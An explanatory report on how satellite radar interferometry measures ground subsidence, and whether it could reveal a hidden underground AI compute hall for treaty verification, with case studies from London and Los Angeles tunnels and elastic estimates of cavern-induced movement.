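# Satellite radar interferometry of ground movement over tunnels, mines and buried halls

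## How satellite radar measures movement of the ground

Satellite radar interferometry, or InSAR, measures small movements of the Earth's surface from orbit. A satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. When it passes over the same place again, days or years later, comparing the two recordings shows how far the ground has moved towards or away from the satellite. The method works at night and through cloud, needs no instruments on the ground, and detects movements of millimetres to centimetres. Geophysicists use it to map earthquakes, volcanoes, glaciers, landslides and land that sinks as people pump out oil or water. The radar archives go back to the early 1990s, so analysts can measure past movement that nobody was monitoring at the time.

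Tunnels and caverns also move the ground above them, and people who search for hidden ones took an early interest in the method. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a study by the JASON scientific advisory group for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, listed comparing images taken at different times among the promising ways to examine buried sites from a distance. *Monitoring Earth’s Subsurface from Space* (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2005) described radar measurements over old nuclear test sites and a London railway tunnel.

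A more recent possibility is a hidden hall full of AI computers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments could check on one another if they agreed to limit AI development. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because covert sites may be hard to find. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied sites on the seabed and judged that building underground would be easier, since technicians can reach the hardware and the digging can be passed off as mining or civil works. Whether radar archives would reveal such a hall depends on how far the ground above it moves and what movement the satellites can measure.

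### The phase of an echo

Satellites measure ground movement with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along the satellite's path into a detailed image. This lets a short antenna match the resolution of a very long one. NASA's Seasat, launched in 1978, was the first satellite to carry such a radar. These radars use wavelengths of about 1 to 30 centimetres, which are long enough to pass through cloud.

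Each pixel of a radar image holds a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude is the strength of the echo. The phase is the point in its cycle that the wave had reached when it came back, expressed as an angle between 0 and 2π radians.

The phase of a single echo gives no usable distance. The wave goes through tens of millions of cycles on its way down and back, and the radar registers only the last fraction of one. A pixel also contains many stones, walls or branches, each with its own small echo, and the phase of their sum is effectively random. But if the stones and walls are still in the same arrangement at the next pass, the random part is the same too, so subtracting one phase from the other removes it and leaves the part due to a change in distance.

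Suppose the ground moves a distance d directly away from the satellite. The pulse then travels 2d further, d on the way down and d on the way back. Every extra wavelength λ of path adds a full cycle of 2π to the phase, so the phase changes by Δφ = 2π × 2d / λ. Turned round, this gives the formula on which the whole method rests:

d = λ × Δφ / 4π

The distance d lies along the line of sight, the slanted direction between satellite and ground. One full cycle of phase, called a fringe, corresponds to half a wavelength of movement. The European Sentinel-1 radar satellites, which supply the data for most current maps, use a wavelength of 5.5 centimetres, so a fringe is 2.75 centimetres, which most authors round to 2.8. NISAR, a US-Indian satellite launched in July 2025, carries a radar with a wavelength of 24 centimetres, which gives a fringe of 12 centimetres. NASA JPL's *US-India Satellite Delivers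 Data, Reveals ‘Hummingbird’ in Antarctica* (2026) announced the public release of NISAR's data in July 2026.

| Band | Wavelength | One fringe | Phase change for 1 mm of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 cm | 1.5 cm | 24° |
| C (Sentinel-1) | 5.5 cm | 2.75 cm | 13° |
| L (NISAR) | 24 cm | 12 cm | 3° |

Short wavelengths give a larger phase change for a given movement, but they are not always the better choice, mainly because of vegetation.

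### From two images to a map of movement

Software first aligns the two images by finding points common to both and shifting one image until its pixels lie on those of the other. Both images have to come from nearly the same viewpoint, and Happer and colleagues warn that careless alignment adds significant noise.

Hills also create fringes, even where the ground has not moved. A satellite never repeats its path exactly, and the gap between its two positions, called the baseline, produces a parallax like that between a person's two eyes. A longer baseline produces more of these fringes. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two groups solved this problem in 1993. A French team used a digital elevation model, a grid of ground heights, to calculate the fringes that the terrain should produce, then subtracted them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California instead took a second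 pair of images, so close together in time that the ground had not moved between them, and used that pair as the record of the terrain. The second method works because the phase from terrain changes only with the baseline and the phase from movement only with time, as lecture notes by Meyer (2023), of the University of Alaska, explain.

Good elevation models now cover most of the world, so the French solution is the usual one. *Near-Real-Time InSAR Phase Estimation for Large-Scale Surface Displacement Monitoring* (Staniewicz, Mirzaee and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind OPERA, a NASA project that maps surface movement across North America. The software applies the correction to each image before comparing images. The worked example in *InSAR In A Nutshell* (Metzger, 2020) applies it after the comparison, but the principle is the same.

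Comparing the two images produces an interferogram, a map of phase differences. For each pixel, the software multiplies the complex number from one date by the conjugate of the number from the other, and the angle of the product is the phase difference. Averaging over blocks of a few tens of pixels reduces noise but makes the map two to ten times coarser than the original images. When the map is printed in colour, with one full cycle of colours per fringe, an earthquake or a sinking town appears as a set of nested rings.

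The rings are still a mixture. *InSARFlow* (2026), a paper on cleaning up interferograms, writes the phase difference as a sum of separate parts:

Δφ = movement + topography + atmosphere + orbit + noise

The orbit term comes from errors in the satellite's estimated position. It usually looks like a smooth tilt across the whole scene, which analysts can fit and remove. The effect of the atmosphere is much harder to remove.

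The phase does not show how many whole cycles the movement covered. With Sentinel-1, a movement of 3 centimetres gives the same phase as one of 0.25 centimetres, because the two differ by one whole cycle, or fringe. Phase unwrapping restores the missing cycles by counting fringes from a place that has not moved. Hooper, in course slides for the European Space Agency, illustrates this with a single row of points. The phase, counted in cycles, rises by 0.25 from each point to the next, except for one step where it falls by 0.75. The software treats the fall as another rise of 0.25 that ran past the end of the cycle, and adds 1.

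A true step of 1.25 cycles between neighbouring points would give the same readings as a step of 0.25. The software rejects the larger step only because unwrapping assumes that neighbouring points differ by less than half a cycle. Half a cycle is just under 1.4 centimetres of movement in Sentinel-1 data, and 6 centimetres at a radar wavelength of 24 centimetres. The assumption can fail at a fresh sinkhole, or where a lake or forest cuts a patch of good data off from the rest. A shallow dip several hundred metres wide stays well within the limit.

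Multiplying the unwrapped phase by λ/4π turns it into millimetres.

### From the slanted line of sight to up and down

Radar satellites point their beam to the side, so one image pair can measure only movement along a slanted line towards or away from the satellite. To recover vertical movement, an analyst needs measurements from a second direction. The satellites provide these because they orbit nearly from pole to pole and see the same spot from both sides. On the northbound (ascending) half of its orbit, Sentinel-1 passes west of the spot and points its beam east. On the southbound (descending) half, it passes east of the spot and points its beam west.

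Let θ be the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, u the upward movement of the ground and e its eastward movement. Count movement towards the satellite as positive, and ignore movement north or south, to which these orbits are almost blind. Then

ascending = u cos θ − e sin θ

descending = u cos θ + e sin θ

Adding the ascending and descending measurements cancels the eastward part and gives the upward movement, u = (ascending + descending) / (2 cos θ). Subtracting the ascending measurement from the descending one gives the eastward movement, e = (descending − ascending) / (2 sin θ).

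At θ = 39 degrees, a typical angle for Sentinel-1, if a patch of ground has sunk 10 millimetres and shifted 4 millimetres east, the ascending pass records 10.3 millimetres of movement away from the satellite and the descending pass records 5.3 millimetres. Neither figure is the true subsidence, but the formulas combine them to recover the 10 millimetres of sinking and the 4 millimetres of eastward movement.

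Measuring movement in all three dimensions requires more data. *A Kalman Filter Framework for Resolving 3D Displacement Field Time Series* (2023) built three line-of-sight maps of the San Francisco Bay Area and combined them with horizontal speeds from satellite positioning stations on the ground.

Satellites do not image every place from both directions. Staniewicz and colleagues found large differences between ascending and descending coverage within North America. With only one direction, analysts commonly assume that all movement is vertical and divide the measured movement by cos θ. This introduces some error over an excavation, because the ground on either side of a dip slides inwards as it sinks. In an ascending image, the inward slide adds to the apparent sinking on the west side and reduces it on the east side, so the dip appears further west than it is. An analyst would have to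 correct for this shift to locate a hidden opening exactly.

### Coherence, and what plants do to it

Everything so far supposes that the stones and walls inside a pixel have kept their arrangement. Coherence is the measure of whether they have. EO College, an online school for remote sensing, defines it as a number from 0, for two radar images with nothing in common, to 1, for two identical ones. In symbols, with s₁ and s₂ the complex pixel values on the two dates, the star marking a complex conjugate and the angle brackets an average over a block of neighbouring pixels,

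coherence = |⟨s₁ s₂*⟩| / √(⟨|s₁|²⟩ ⟨|s₂|²⟩)

If every pixel in the block shows the same phase difference, the products in the numerator all point the same way and add up. If the differences are random, the products point in all directions and cancel.

A field that sinks evenly by a centimetre keeps its coherence because everything in it moves together. Coherence falls when the scatterers move relative to one another, as leaves and twigs constantly do. At a wavelength of 5.5 centimetres, much of the echo from a wood or a crop comes from them. If a leaf hangs 1.4 centimetres nearer to the satellite than it did on the last pass, the phase of its echo shifts by half a cycle. When thousands of leaves shift by different amounts, the phase of their combined echo changes randomly, and the change does not measure ground movement.

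A longer wavelength helps because the same shift of a leaf takes up less than a quarter as much of the cycle, and because much more of the pulse passes through the leaves to the ground. NASA (2024), answering trainees' questions, said that dense leaves can destroy coherence in C-band and X-band data, while NISAR's L-band radar will mostly pass through the crop. Ploughing and fresh snow affect the echo in a similar way to dense leaves, and the OPERA project leaves out winter images in snowy northern regions because of the snow.

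Coherence also falls as the time between images grows. In a simulation by Staniewicz and colleagues, it decays exponentially with a time constant of 60 days. It drops to 0.82 after twelve days, the usual interval between Sentinel-1 passes, to 0.37 after two months and to 0.05 after six. Ordinary interferograms in the simulation did much worse than the theoretical optimum after about 30 days. On land that behaves like this, the obvious test for a hidden excavation, comparing an image from before the digging with one from after, produces pure noise. City blocks and bare desert, however, hold their coherence for years.

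### Why one pair is not enough

Even over a desert, careful processing of just two images cannot remove the error caused by water vapour in the air. Vapour slows the radar pulse slightly, which makes its path look longer. If the air on the second date adds an extra centimetre to the apparent distance each way, the map shows a centimetre of sinking that never happened. A longer wavelength does not reduce this error. The delay is a smaller fraction of a fringe, but each fringe represents more millimetres of movement, so the false movement is the same. *InSARFlow* notes that removing the atmospheric part remains challenging, and treats it as negligible or as another kind of noise.

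The weather on one date has little to do with the weather twelve days later, but sinking ground keeps sinking. Averaging over many dates therefore reduces the error caused by weather and preserves the movement. If each image had a random error of 10 millimetres, an assumed round figure, the average of 25 images would have an error of 10/√25, or 2 millimetres. Averaging is how the method achieves a precision finer than a centimetre. It needs dozens of images and produces a time series, which gives the movement of one point at every date in the stack.

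Two families of methods measure ground movement, and *Present-Day Surface Deformation of Sicily Derived From Sentinel-1 InSAR Time-Series* (2022) distinguishes them by what each assumes is stable. The persistent-scatterer method looks for single points whose echo stays steady for years. Most are parts of buildings or outcrops of rock. One such object can dominate its pixel, so the method keeps the radar's full resolution. It compares every image with one chosen primary image. A common test for a good point divides the standard deviation of its brightness by the mean, and OPERA's software accepts the point if the ratio is below 0.2. The method finds many points in a town but may find none in a forest.

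The small-baseline method measures more of the countryside, but at a coarser resolution. It averages neighbouring pixels to raise their coherence, and it pairs only images taken close together in time and from nearby orbital positions. A pair taken three years apart may be useless even when each twelve-day pair in between is fairly good, so the method links the short pairs into a chain that spans the whole period. A stack of T images allows T(T − 1)/2 interferograms, so the 91 images from three years of passes at twelve-day intervals give 4,095 possible pairs.

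Each interferogram gives the difference in the ground's position between two dates, and the software solves for the set of positions that best fits all the differences. If a point sinks 3 millimetres between the first date and the second, and 4 between the second and the third, the interferogram between the first and third should show 7. If it is off by 27.5 millimetres, exactly one fringe, the unwrapping has lost a cycle there. Staniewicz and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute misfits, rather than the sum of their squares as was the older practice, so that one such error does not distort the results for other dates. *DefoEye* (2026), a software package for Sentinel-1 data, keeps low-coherence pixels that older programs would discard, but gives them less weight in the solution.

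Soil moisture shifts the phase slightly from one pass to the next, and over a chain of many short-interval pairs these shifts can add up to a false reading of movement. Phase linking, the technique used in the OPERA software, partly addresses this by using long-interval pairs as well as short ones to estimate a single consistent phase for each date. Because the computation grows quickly with the number of images, the software processes 15 at a time, about six months' worth, and condenses each batch into one summary image that it includes in the next batch.

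Some methods also remove the delay caused by weather directly. Part of the delay follows the terrain, since there is more air above a valley than above a peak, and *DefoEye* estimates that part and subtracts it. Every interferogram that uses a given date contains that date's weather, so to estimate the rest, the program averages the pairs that end on the date against those that begin on it. This cancels any steady movement and leaves mainly the weather of that day. It does this three times. The San Francisco study uses a less selective method, a filter that damps everything that varies on timescales shorter than 300 days. The filter would also shrink a real movement that came and went within a season, though one that built up over three years should mostly survive.

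Interferometry measures movement relative to a point or area that the analyst treats as still. The choice of reference matters for the slow tilt of a continent, but hardly at all for a local dip, which has undisturbed ground a kilometre away. Two points that close together also sit under nearly the same air, so much of the weather's effect on the signal cancels between them before any averaging.

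### How an excavation moves the surface

An excavation can cause such movement in four ways. First, the ground closes in on the opening because the material that supported it is gone, and the lost volume appears at the surface as a shallow dip called the settlement trough. Happer and colleagues note that this settling can continue for more than a year after digging over tunnels in soil. Second, the roof may collapse. As broken rock falls into the opening, the empty space moves upwards, and it leaves a crater if it reaches the surface. Livermore calls this chimneying. Third, groundwater that drains into the opening lowers the water pressure in the surrounding soil and rock, which then compress, sometimes far from the opening. Fourth, heat from whatever operates inside makes the rock expand and pushes the surface up.

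Closure and collapse depend mainly on the strength of the ground and the depth of the opening. Drainage depends mainly on how well the builders seal the walls, and heating mainly on what the opening is used for. One can quantify these effects only for a particular hall.

### The example hall

The example hall is a hypothetical 150-megawatt compute site in a set of parallel rock caverns. It has 50,000 square metres of floor and is 10 metres high, for an excavated volume of 500,000 cubic metres. It lies 200 metres below the surface and takes three years to dig.

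The power figure comes from Teague and colleagues, who based it on a training run using 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's 2022 AI chip. The chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, or 700 watts each. Processors, network cards, power supplies and switches bring the total to roughly 150 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips draw more power, and Teague and colleagues put a plausible high end at 200 megawatts.

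One can check the assumed floor area against Lefdal Mine Datacenter, which occupies an old mine on the west coast of Norway. Business Norway lists 120,000 square metres of computer space there, and the industry directory Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* describes six levels with 75 chambers, on average 100 metres long, off a spiral access road 14 metres wide. The mine has room for 200 megawatts of computing, according to Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*, but much less has been running. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Data Centers* (2023) reported that a new grid connection raised the available power from 20 to 80 megawatts.

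The example hall has a little over 40 per cent of Lefdal's floor area and three quarters of its planned load, which gives 3 kilowatts per square metre, against 1.7 at Lefdal. The higher density looks reasonable for AI hardware. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports growing demand at Lefdal for racks of 30 kilowatts and more. At 30 kilowatts per rack, the example hall would hold 5,000 racks with 10 square metres for each, including aisles and cooling equipment.

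In one respect, the comparison overstates how easy a hall would be to find, because the example hall is entirely new excavation. Lefdal's owners moved into chambers that miners had already cut, and an operator who did the same would have little left to dig. If the pillars between the example hall's caverns are as wide as the caverns, the site covers about 100,000 square metres, equal to a square about 320 metres on a side. OPERA's maps have a measurement point every 30 metres, so about 110 points would lie directly above the hall.

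## The case that underground construction leaves a readable record

The proposal to search for buried sites with radar started from a civil engineering problem. Tunnels can crack the buildings above them, so engineers have spent decades measuring how far the ground settles. Many of the movements they recorded are large enough for a radar satellite to measure.

Happer and colleagues traced the settlement to tunnelling crews removing more ground than the finished tunnel occupies, typically about 10 per cent more for a pipeline tunnel. The excess is soil that squeezes into the opening during the work. The resulting settlement trough is 5 to 10 times as wide as the tunnel. Over pipeline tunnels a few metres across, at depths from a few metres to a few tens of metres, the ground settles by at most 1 to 10 centimetres, depending on the tunnel.

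The trough over a tunnel in clay at Willington Quay, England, was almost four times as deep after 16 months as after three weeks. Happer and colleagues concluded that because the ground settles for so long, analysts could choose the dates of their images fairly freely, and that even images taken after construction ended would be useful. An intelligence agency that learned of a tunnel some months late could still measure the settlement.

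They expected radar to detect these troughs because most are deeper than 3 centimetres, the wavelength of an X-band radar. Interferometry can detect shallower ones, because a movement of 3 centimetres produces two whole fringes and the method can resolve a small part of one. A later Livermore report by Foxall, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), *Detection and Characterization of Underground Facilities by Stochastic Inversion and Modeling*, lists an approximate precision of 1 millimetre for two X-band satellite systems, a thirtieth of the wavelength. Weather often makes the practical limit coarser.

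### Broad, faint subsidence

The troughs in the JASON study are tens of metres wide. Paul Vincent, a geophysicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, extended the argument to much broader movements. According to the laboratory's 2005 article on his team's work, underground facilities often make the surface subside very slightly, for example by 1 centimetre across an area one to several kilometres wide. Satellite photographs can show craters and cracks, but not a dip this gentle. Surveyors could measure it if they had access to the site and a reason to go there. Satellite radar requires neither, and *Next-Generation InSAR Ground-Truth Data and Techniques*, by Buckley, Vincent and Gudipati, describes the method as especially valuable in regions that outsiders cannot enter.

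A simple calculation gives the amount of ground that the example hall would have to lose to produce such a dip. Treat the dip as a cone 1 kilometre across and 1 centimetre deep at the centre. Its volume is

π × 500² × 0.01 / 3 ≈ 2,600 cubic metres

This is about 0.5 per cent of the 500,000 cubic metres excavated. Foxall and colleagues record a loss of 1.3 per cent for a London Underground tunnel in stiff clay at Green Park. The same percentage at the example hall would make the cone 2.5 centimetres deep, and JASON's 10 per cent would make it 19 centimetres. If all the lost volume reaches the surface, as these figures assume, even a well-built hall in soft ground would leave a measurable dip.

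However, the figure of 1 centimetre over a kilometre has a weak basis. *New signatures of underground nuclear tests revealed by satellite radar interferometry* (Vincent, Larsen and colleagues, 2003) had used almost the same words about subsidence over nuclear tests in Nevada, where explosions had shattered the rock. Livermore's article then applied them to tunnels. The Livermore team also assumes damage when it predicts movement over a tunnel. It enters the size, shape and depth of a cavity into a computer model and then makes the cavity partly collapse. The ground over a cavern with sound walls might sink far less.

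### What the satellites recorded over London

Livermore's main example of a tunnel was the Jubilee line extension in London, which opened in 1999. Vincent's team found 2 centimetres of subsidence above it. The article calls this "previously undetected", but according to BBC News' *London's sinking feeling* (2002), a British company, NPA Satellite Mapping, had already measured more than 2 centimetres of sinking there in European radar images from 1996 to 2000. Nine days after the BBC report, a minister told the British Parliament that the reported levels were consistent with monitoring during and after construction (Hansard, 2002). Engineers told the trade magazine Tunnels & Tunnelling that they had expected the settlement.

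Surveyors on the ground had independently measured much the same movement, so the correction strengthens the case for the method, even though it weakens Livermore's claim of a discovery.

A second tunnel in the NPA survey fits Livermore's description better. The images also showed sinking along an electricity cable tunnel between Battersea and Putney, though its owner, London Electricity, told the BBC that it knew of no subsidence there. Buckley, Vincent and Yang (2005), in *New Ground Truth Capability from InSAR Time Series Analysis*, later studied what appears to be the same tunnel. They started with 31 images from 1992 to 2001, discarded four because of the weather, and combined 211 maps of movement into a time series. The ground above the tunnel sank steadily from 1993 to 2001. The tunnel lies about 18 metres down in thick clay, which they suspected was slowly creeping.

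Thomas (2017), in *Satellite monitoring for London*, reports that a cable tunnel in that part of the city was built between 1992 and 1995. If this is the tunnel that Buckley and colleagues studied, the ground kept sinking for about six years after the digging stopped. Thomas also reports that the ground kept settling after construction at Bond Street, a Crossrail station, but levelled off towards the end of the work at Whitechapel, on the same line.

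A spokesman for NPA said that the map of subsidence looked strikingly like a map of the two tunnels, but he would not say for certain that construction was responsible. Other experts suggested drier summers and wetter winters, which make clay shrink and swell. The shape of the sinking areas pointed to the tunnels, because they formed long bands that followed the tunnel routes. A buried hall would produce a rounded dip, which an analyst could not match to a route.

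### From a dip to the size of the opening

Foxall and colleagues give the fullest later statement of the view. They wanted first to search large regions for underground facilities, using maps with a resolution of about 20 metres, and then to examine suspicious places at about 1 metre. They hoped to calculate the location, depth, shape and volume of an opening from surface movement, and so narrow down what its owners could be doing inside.

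They tested the first step on the Red Line of the Los Angeles metro, which has two tunnels, each 6.3 metres in diameter. Most of the route runs through soft sediment under city streets, where coherence is good. They downloaded 39 archived images from the European satellites ERS-1 and ERS-2 and compared them in pairs. Pairs that spanned the digging showed a line of sinking ground along the tunnels, though streaks of low coherence hid it in places. Averaging the interferograms from 1993 to 1995 made the line much clearer. It then matched the known route, including a bend towards the mountains that no single interferogram had shown.

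Even so, the signal was weak. In cross-sections over the tunnels, the ground sank by about one standard deviation of the noise. The signal was convincing because it continued for kilometres along a route the team already knew. Foxall and colleagues acknowledge that the route would be unknown in a real search. One way to automate the search is to compare each map with a template of the expected movement, but nobody has a template for a secret site.

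For the second step, they adapted a program that generates thousands of trial tunnels, calculates the surface movement each would cause, and keeps those that fit the measurements. They tested it on simulated movement over a tunnel modelled on a trial section of the Heathrow Express railway. Given the depth, the program located the tunnel's centre to within 10 metres and its direction to within a few degrees. The length was uncertain by about 50 metres at each end. Real ground would be harder, because none of the simple settlement models the team reviewed was accurate enough for this purpose.

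Size is particularly hard to infer. In many of these models, surface movement depends on the volume of ground lost, so a large opening that loses ground equal to a small percentage of its volume can produce the same dip as a small one that loses a large percentage. The 2,600 cubic metres in the calculation above could be 0.5 per cent of the example hall or 5 per cent of a hall a tenth as large. An analyst might therefore locate an excavation without knowing whether it could hold 100,000 chips or 10,000.

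### The argument from archives

Radar satellites image the ground on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a site. The builders of a hidden hall can disguise the entrance, scatter the excavated rock and keep lorries off the roads when a satellite is due, but they cannot alter images that a foreign space agency has already stored. If an informant reveals the hall after its completion, an analyst can still examine the images from before and during the digging.

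An archive of radar images removes a weakness in the JASON argument, provided the satellites recorded the site while the crews were digging. Happer and colleagues relied on settlement continuing after construction, which sometimes happened in London's clay. In Los Angeles, however, the averaged interferograms from after construction showed no sinking along the tunnels. An archive lets the analyst look for settlement during construction instead, but it may not cover that period. The one that Foxall and colleagues used had no images of Los Angeles from 1994, the main period of construction.

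Old images also become more useful as processing improves. In *Retrospective InSAR Analysis of East London*, Scoular, Ghail and colleagues studied eight years of ERS data that predate the Lee Tunnel, a sewer tunnel built between 2010 and 2016. During construction, the crew hit an unexpected hollow filled with loose sediment. The old data showed an unusual pattern of movement there, which engineers could have noticed before digging if anyone had processed the images.

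Analysts sometimes find tunnelling while looking for something else. *Using InSAR to identify potential geotechnical hazards for tideway east*, a thesis from Imperial College London, was meant to record ground conditions before work began on a sewer tunnel. Much of the subsidence along the route came from building Crossrail and pumping groundwater for it. Geomatic Ventures mapped ground movement across the whole United Kingdom using routine satellite images from 2015 to 2017, and the trade magazine EOmag lists tunnelling for the London Underground among the hazards the map highlights. The company also found a bowl about 500 metres wide at Kennington in south London, sinking by more than a centimetre a year at its centre. ITV's *Northern Line extension causes Kennington to sink* (2018) reports that the company thought a shaft for the extension was the most likely cause.

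In all these cases the analysts could look up what engineers had been building nearby. They could not do this for a secret site, which is why a tip matters so much. Suppose noise alone produces a convincing dip at one place in a thousand. A search of 100,000 places would turn up about 100 false dips, and someone would have to investigate each one. If an informant names one hillside, the chance of a false dip there is only one in a thousand. The tip also supplies rough dates, so the analyst can check whether the ground began to sink when the digging is supposed to have started.

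In slides on monitoring nuclear sites, Shin, of the Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, suggests that radar could help provide assurance that a country has no undeclared facilities. Ground that has not moved is evidence that nobody has dug beneath it only if a hall of the suspected size and depth would almost certainly have moved the surface by a measurable amount. Confirming a tip is easier, because a clear dip in the right place at the right time is informative even if many halls would cause no dip.

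### Depth, rock and ground cover

Supporters of this view limit it to certain kinds of ground. Happer and colleagues describe substantial settlement only for structures that lie within a few metres to a few tens of metres of the surface and above basement rock, the hard old rock beneath soil and sediment. Foxall and colleagues conclude that detection is possible "under favorable circumstances", by which they mean a shallow tunnel in soil or soft rock, under a city or a dry region.

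The same lost volume produces a wider and shallower dip when it is deeper underground. Researchers have still expected to detect movement from depths somewhat below JASON's range. Imperial College London's *Jenny Scoular*, a description of the doctoral project behind the thesis, predicted that a Thames sewer tunnel 45 to 60 metres deep would cause millimetres of subsidence across about a kilometre, and that satellites would detect it. The plan was to place metal reflectors along the route to check the measurements.

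The example hall is more than three times as deep as that tunnel and lies in rock, so it falls outside both of JASON's limits. Supporters of the view can reply that radar does not have to settle the matter alone. Happer and colleagues repeat a common saying in reports on underground facilities, that there are "no silver bullets". They expect analysts to combine many inconclusive sources. A faint dip might strengthen the evidence from an informant's report or an unexplained power line.

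Supporters of this view also argue that excavation can move the ground by disturbing groundwater, even where the rock does not close in. After the metro was dug in Los Angeles, the ground above two sections rose over a wider area than had sunk. Foxall and colleagues think the excavation had disturbed the groundwater, and they note that the same might happen at sites in hard rock. Strong rock can hold a cavern open with very little movement and still let water drain into it through cracks, so groundwater changes may offer the best chance of detecting a deep hall.

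## The case that a deep hall in strong rock moves the surface too little

Tunnel engineers have traditionally expected almost no subsidence above deep openings in crystalline rock, such as granite and gneiss. Zangerl, Evans and colleagues (2008) note in *Consolidation settlements above deep tunnels in fractured crystalline rock* that few people consider it large enough to worry about. Nearly all known cases of troublesome settlement from tunnel drainage involved shallow tunnels in soft soil. If the traditional expectation is right, the troughs over London and Los Angeles are little help in predicting movement above the example hall, which lies in rock 200 metres down.

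A deep hall in strong rock is expected to move the surface very little because of how the rock responds to digging. Soil squeezes into an opening permanently, but strong rock springs inwards by a few millimetres and stops, and the weight above the opening shifts to the rock on either side, as in an arch. Norway has many examples. Olsson and Nilsen (2025), in *Guide to EUROCK 2025 Pre-Congress tour*, mention a mine cavern at Skorovatn with a span of 65 metres and practically no roof support. Norwegian hydropower companies have also cut ten caverns, eight of them in gneiss or granite, to hold cushions of compressed air that damp surges in their water tunnels. According to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Publication No. 26* (2020), all ten are essentially unlined, and none has had notable problems with rock stability.

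The theory of elasticity turns this expectation into numbers.

### Closure of the opening

An elastic material deforms in proportion to the load on it and recovers when the load is removed. Its response is described by Young's modulus, E, and Poisson's ratio, ν. Young's modulus is the pressure on a block divided by the fraction by which the block shortens. Poisson's ratio is the fraction by which the block widens divided by the fraction by which it shortens. The rock around the example hall is assumed to have E = 30 gigapascals and ν = 0.25, so a pressure of 30 megapascals, about 300 atmospheres, shortens it by one part in a thousand. Its stiffness against shearing, G = E/[2(1 + ν)], is 12 gigapascals.

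These are ordinary values for hard rock. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society uses an E of 30 gigapascals and a Poisson's ratio of 0.28 in a calculation for a propane store. For the granite at the Gotthard pass in Switzerland, Zangerl and colleagues use measurements from a similar granite, which correspond to an E of about 37 gigapascals.

With a density of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, the rock pressure at the depth of the hall is

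p = 2,700 × 9.81 × 200 ≈ 5.3 megapascals

The simplest model replaces the hall with one spherical cavity of the same volume, which has a radius a of 49 metres. Before the digging, the rock inside the sphere pushed outwards on its surroundings with the pressure p. Once it is gone, the wall moves inwards by pa/4G, or 5.4 millimetres. The movement weakens with the square of the distance from the centre, which leaves 0.33 millimetres at 200 metres. That would be the answer deep inside a solid body. The surface has nothing above it to resist the movement, which makes the movement there larger by a factor of 4(1 − ν), or 3. Multiplying these steps together gives, for a cavity at depth d,

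subsidence = (1 − ν) p a³ / (G d²) ≈ 1.0 millimetre

Volcanologists use the same formula for magma chambers. Kiyoo Mogi published it in 1958 to explain how the ground sank around Sakurajima in Japan after the volcano's 1914 eruption. The University of South Florida's *Deformation due to a buried point-like pressure source* fits the formula to the old survey data and obtains a loss of 0.65 cubic kilometres from the chamber. Geologists estimate that 0.5 to 1.5 cubic kilometres of lava came out. Lubarda and Lubarda (2019), in *On the Kelvin, Boussinesq, and Mindlin problems*, give equations for a source of expansion below a free surface, and these reduce to the same result directly above the source.

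The formula assumes that the cavity is small compared with its depth. The University of South Florida gives the limit as a radius of one third of the depth, and the hall's radius is a quarter of its depth. *Analysis of a Mogi-type model describing surface deformations* (2016) mentions a more exact version by McTigue for spheres of finite size, which would change the figure for the hall by less than 2 per cent. The uncertainty about the rock is far greater. The model assumes uniform rock under a flat surface, with no permanent deformation.

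The walls of the sphere close in by a total volume of πa³p/G, about 165 cubic metres. That is 0.03 per cent of the excavated volume, compared with 1.3 per cent for the London Underground tunnel at Green Park, which was dug in stiff clay. It is about a sixteenth of the 2,600 cubic metres needed to produce Livermore's dip of 1 centimetre across a kilometre.

### The lift from the missing weight

Excavation also makes the ground lighter. The builders of the example hall remove 1.35 million tonnes of rock, with a weight W of 13 billion newtons. If they haul it away instead of piling it above the hall, the rock underneath rebounds. The effect is the same as that of an upward force W at the depth of the hall, and it raises the surface directly above by

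uplift = W (3 − 2ν) / (4πGd) ≈ 1.1 millimetres

In 1936, Raymond Mindlin solved the problem of a force buried in an elastic body. Apostol (2016), in *Elastic Equilibrium of the Half-Space Revisited. Mindlin and Boussinesq Problems*, derives the solution by another method, and his equation for the surface gives the formula above directly over the force.

The lift almost cancels the subsidence, and this is no accident of the chosen numbers. The rock pressure and the missing weight both come from the density of the rock. Writing the pressure as p = Wd/V, with V the volume of the sphere, turns the subsidence into 3(1 − ν)W/(4πGd). Its ratio to the uplift is then

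(3 − 3ν) / (3 − 2ν) = 0.9

For any small, deep sphere in rock with this Poisson's ratio, closure cancels nine tenths of the lift at the centre, regardless of the rock's stiffness or the sphere's exact depth and size. Over the example hall, the centre still rises by 0.1 millimetres. The lift spreads more widely than the dip caused by closure, so the largest rise, just under 0.3 millimetres, is in a ring about 240 metres from the centre.

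The cancellation depends on the rock pressing equally from all sides. Many rocks are under more pressure from the sides than from above, and the two effects would then cancel less completely, though each is only about a millimetre.

### Flat caverns and their pillars

A sphere is a poor likeness of caverns 10 metres high spread over 100,000 square metres, and flat openings close more easily than round ones. A second estimate therefore starts from the pillars between the caverns, which take up half of the site. Before the digging, they carried only the rock directly above them. Afterwards they carry the rock above the caverns as well, so the pressure on them doubles. For pillars of height h, the extra load causes a shortening of

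p h / E = 5.3 megapascals × 10 metres / 30 gigapascals ≈ 1.8 millimetres

The pillars also press into the roof and floor, and they press further when the caverns are wider. If caverns and pillars all have the same width w, elastic theory for a long row of flat slots gives an extra closure of about 0.88(1 − ν²)pw/E. The gas stores listed by the Norwegian Tunnelling Society are 20 or 21 metres wide. At 20 metres, the formula gives 2.9 millimetres, which brings the total closure to 4.7 millimetres.

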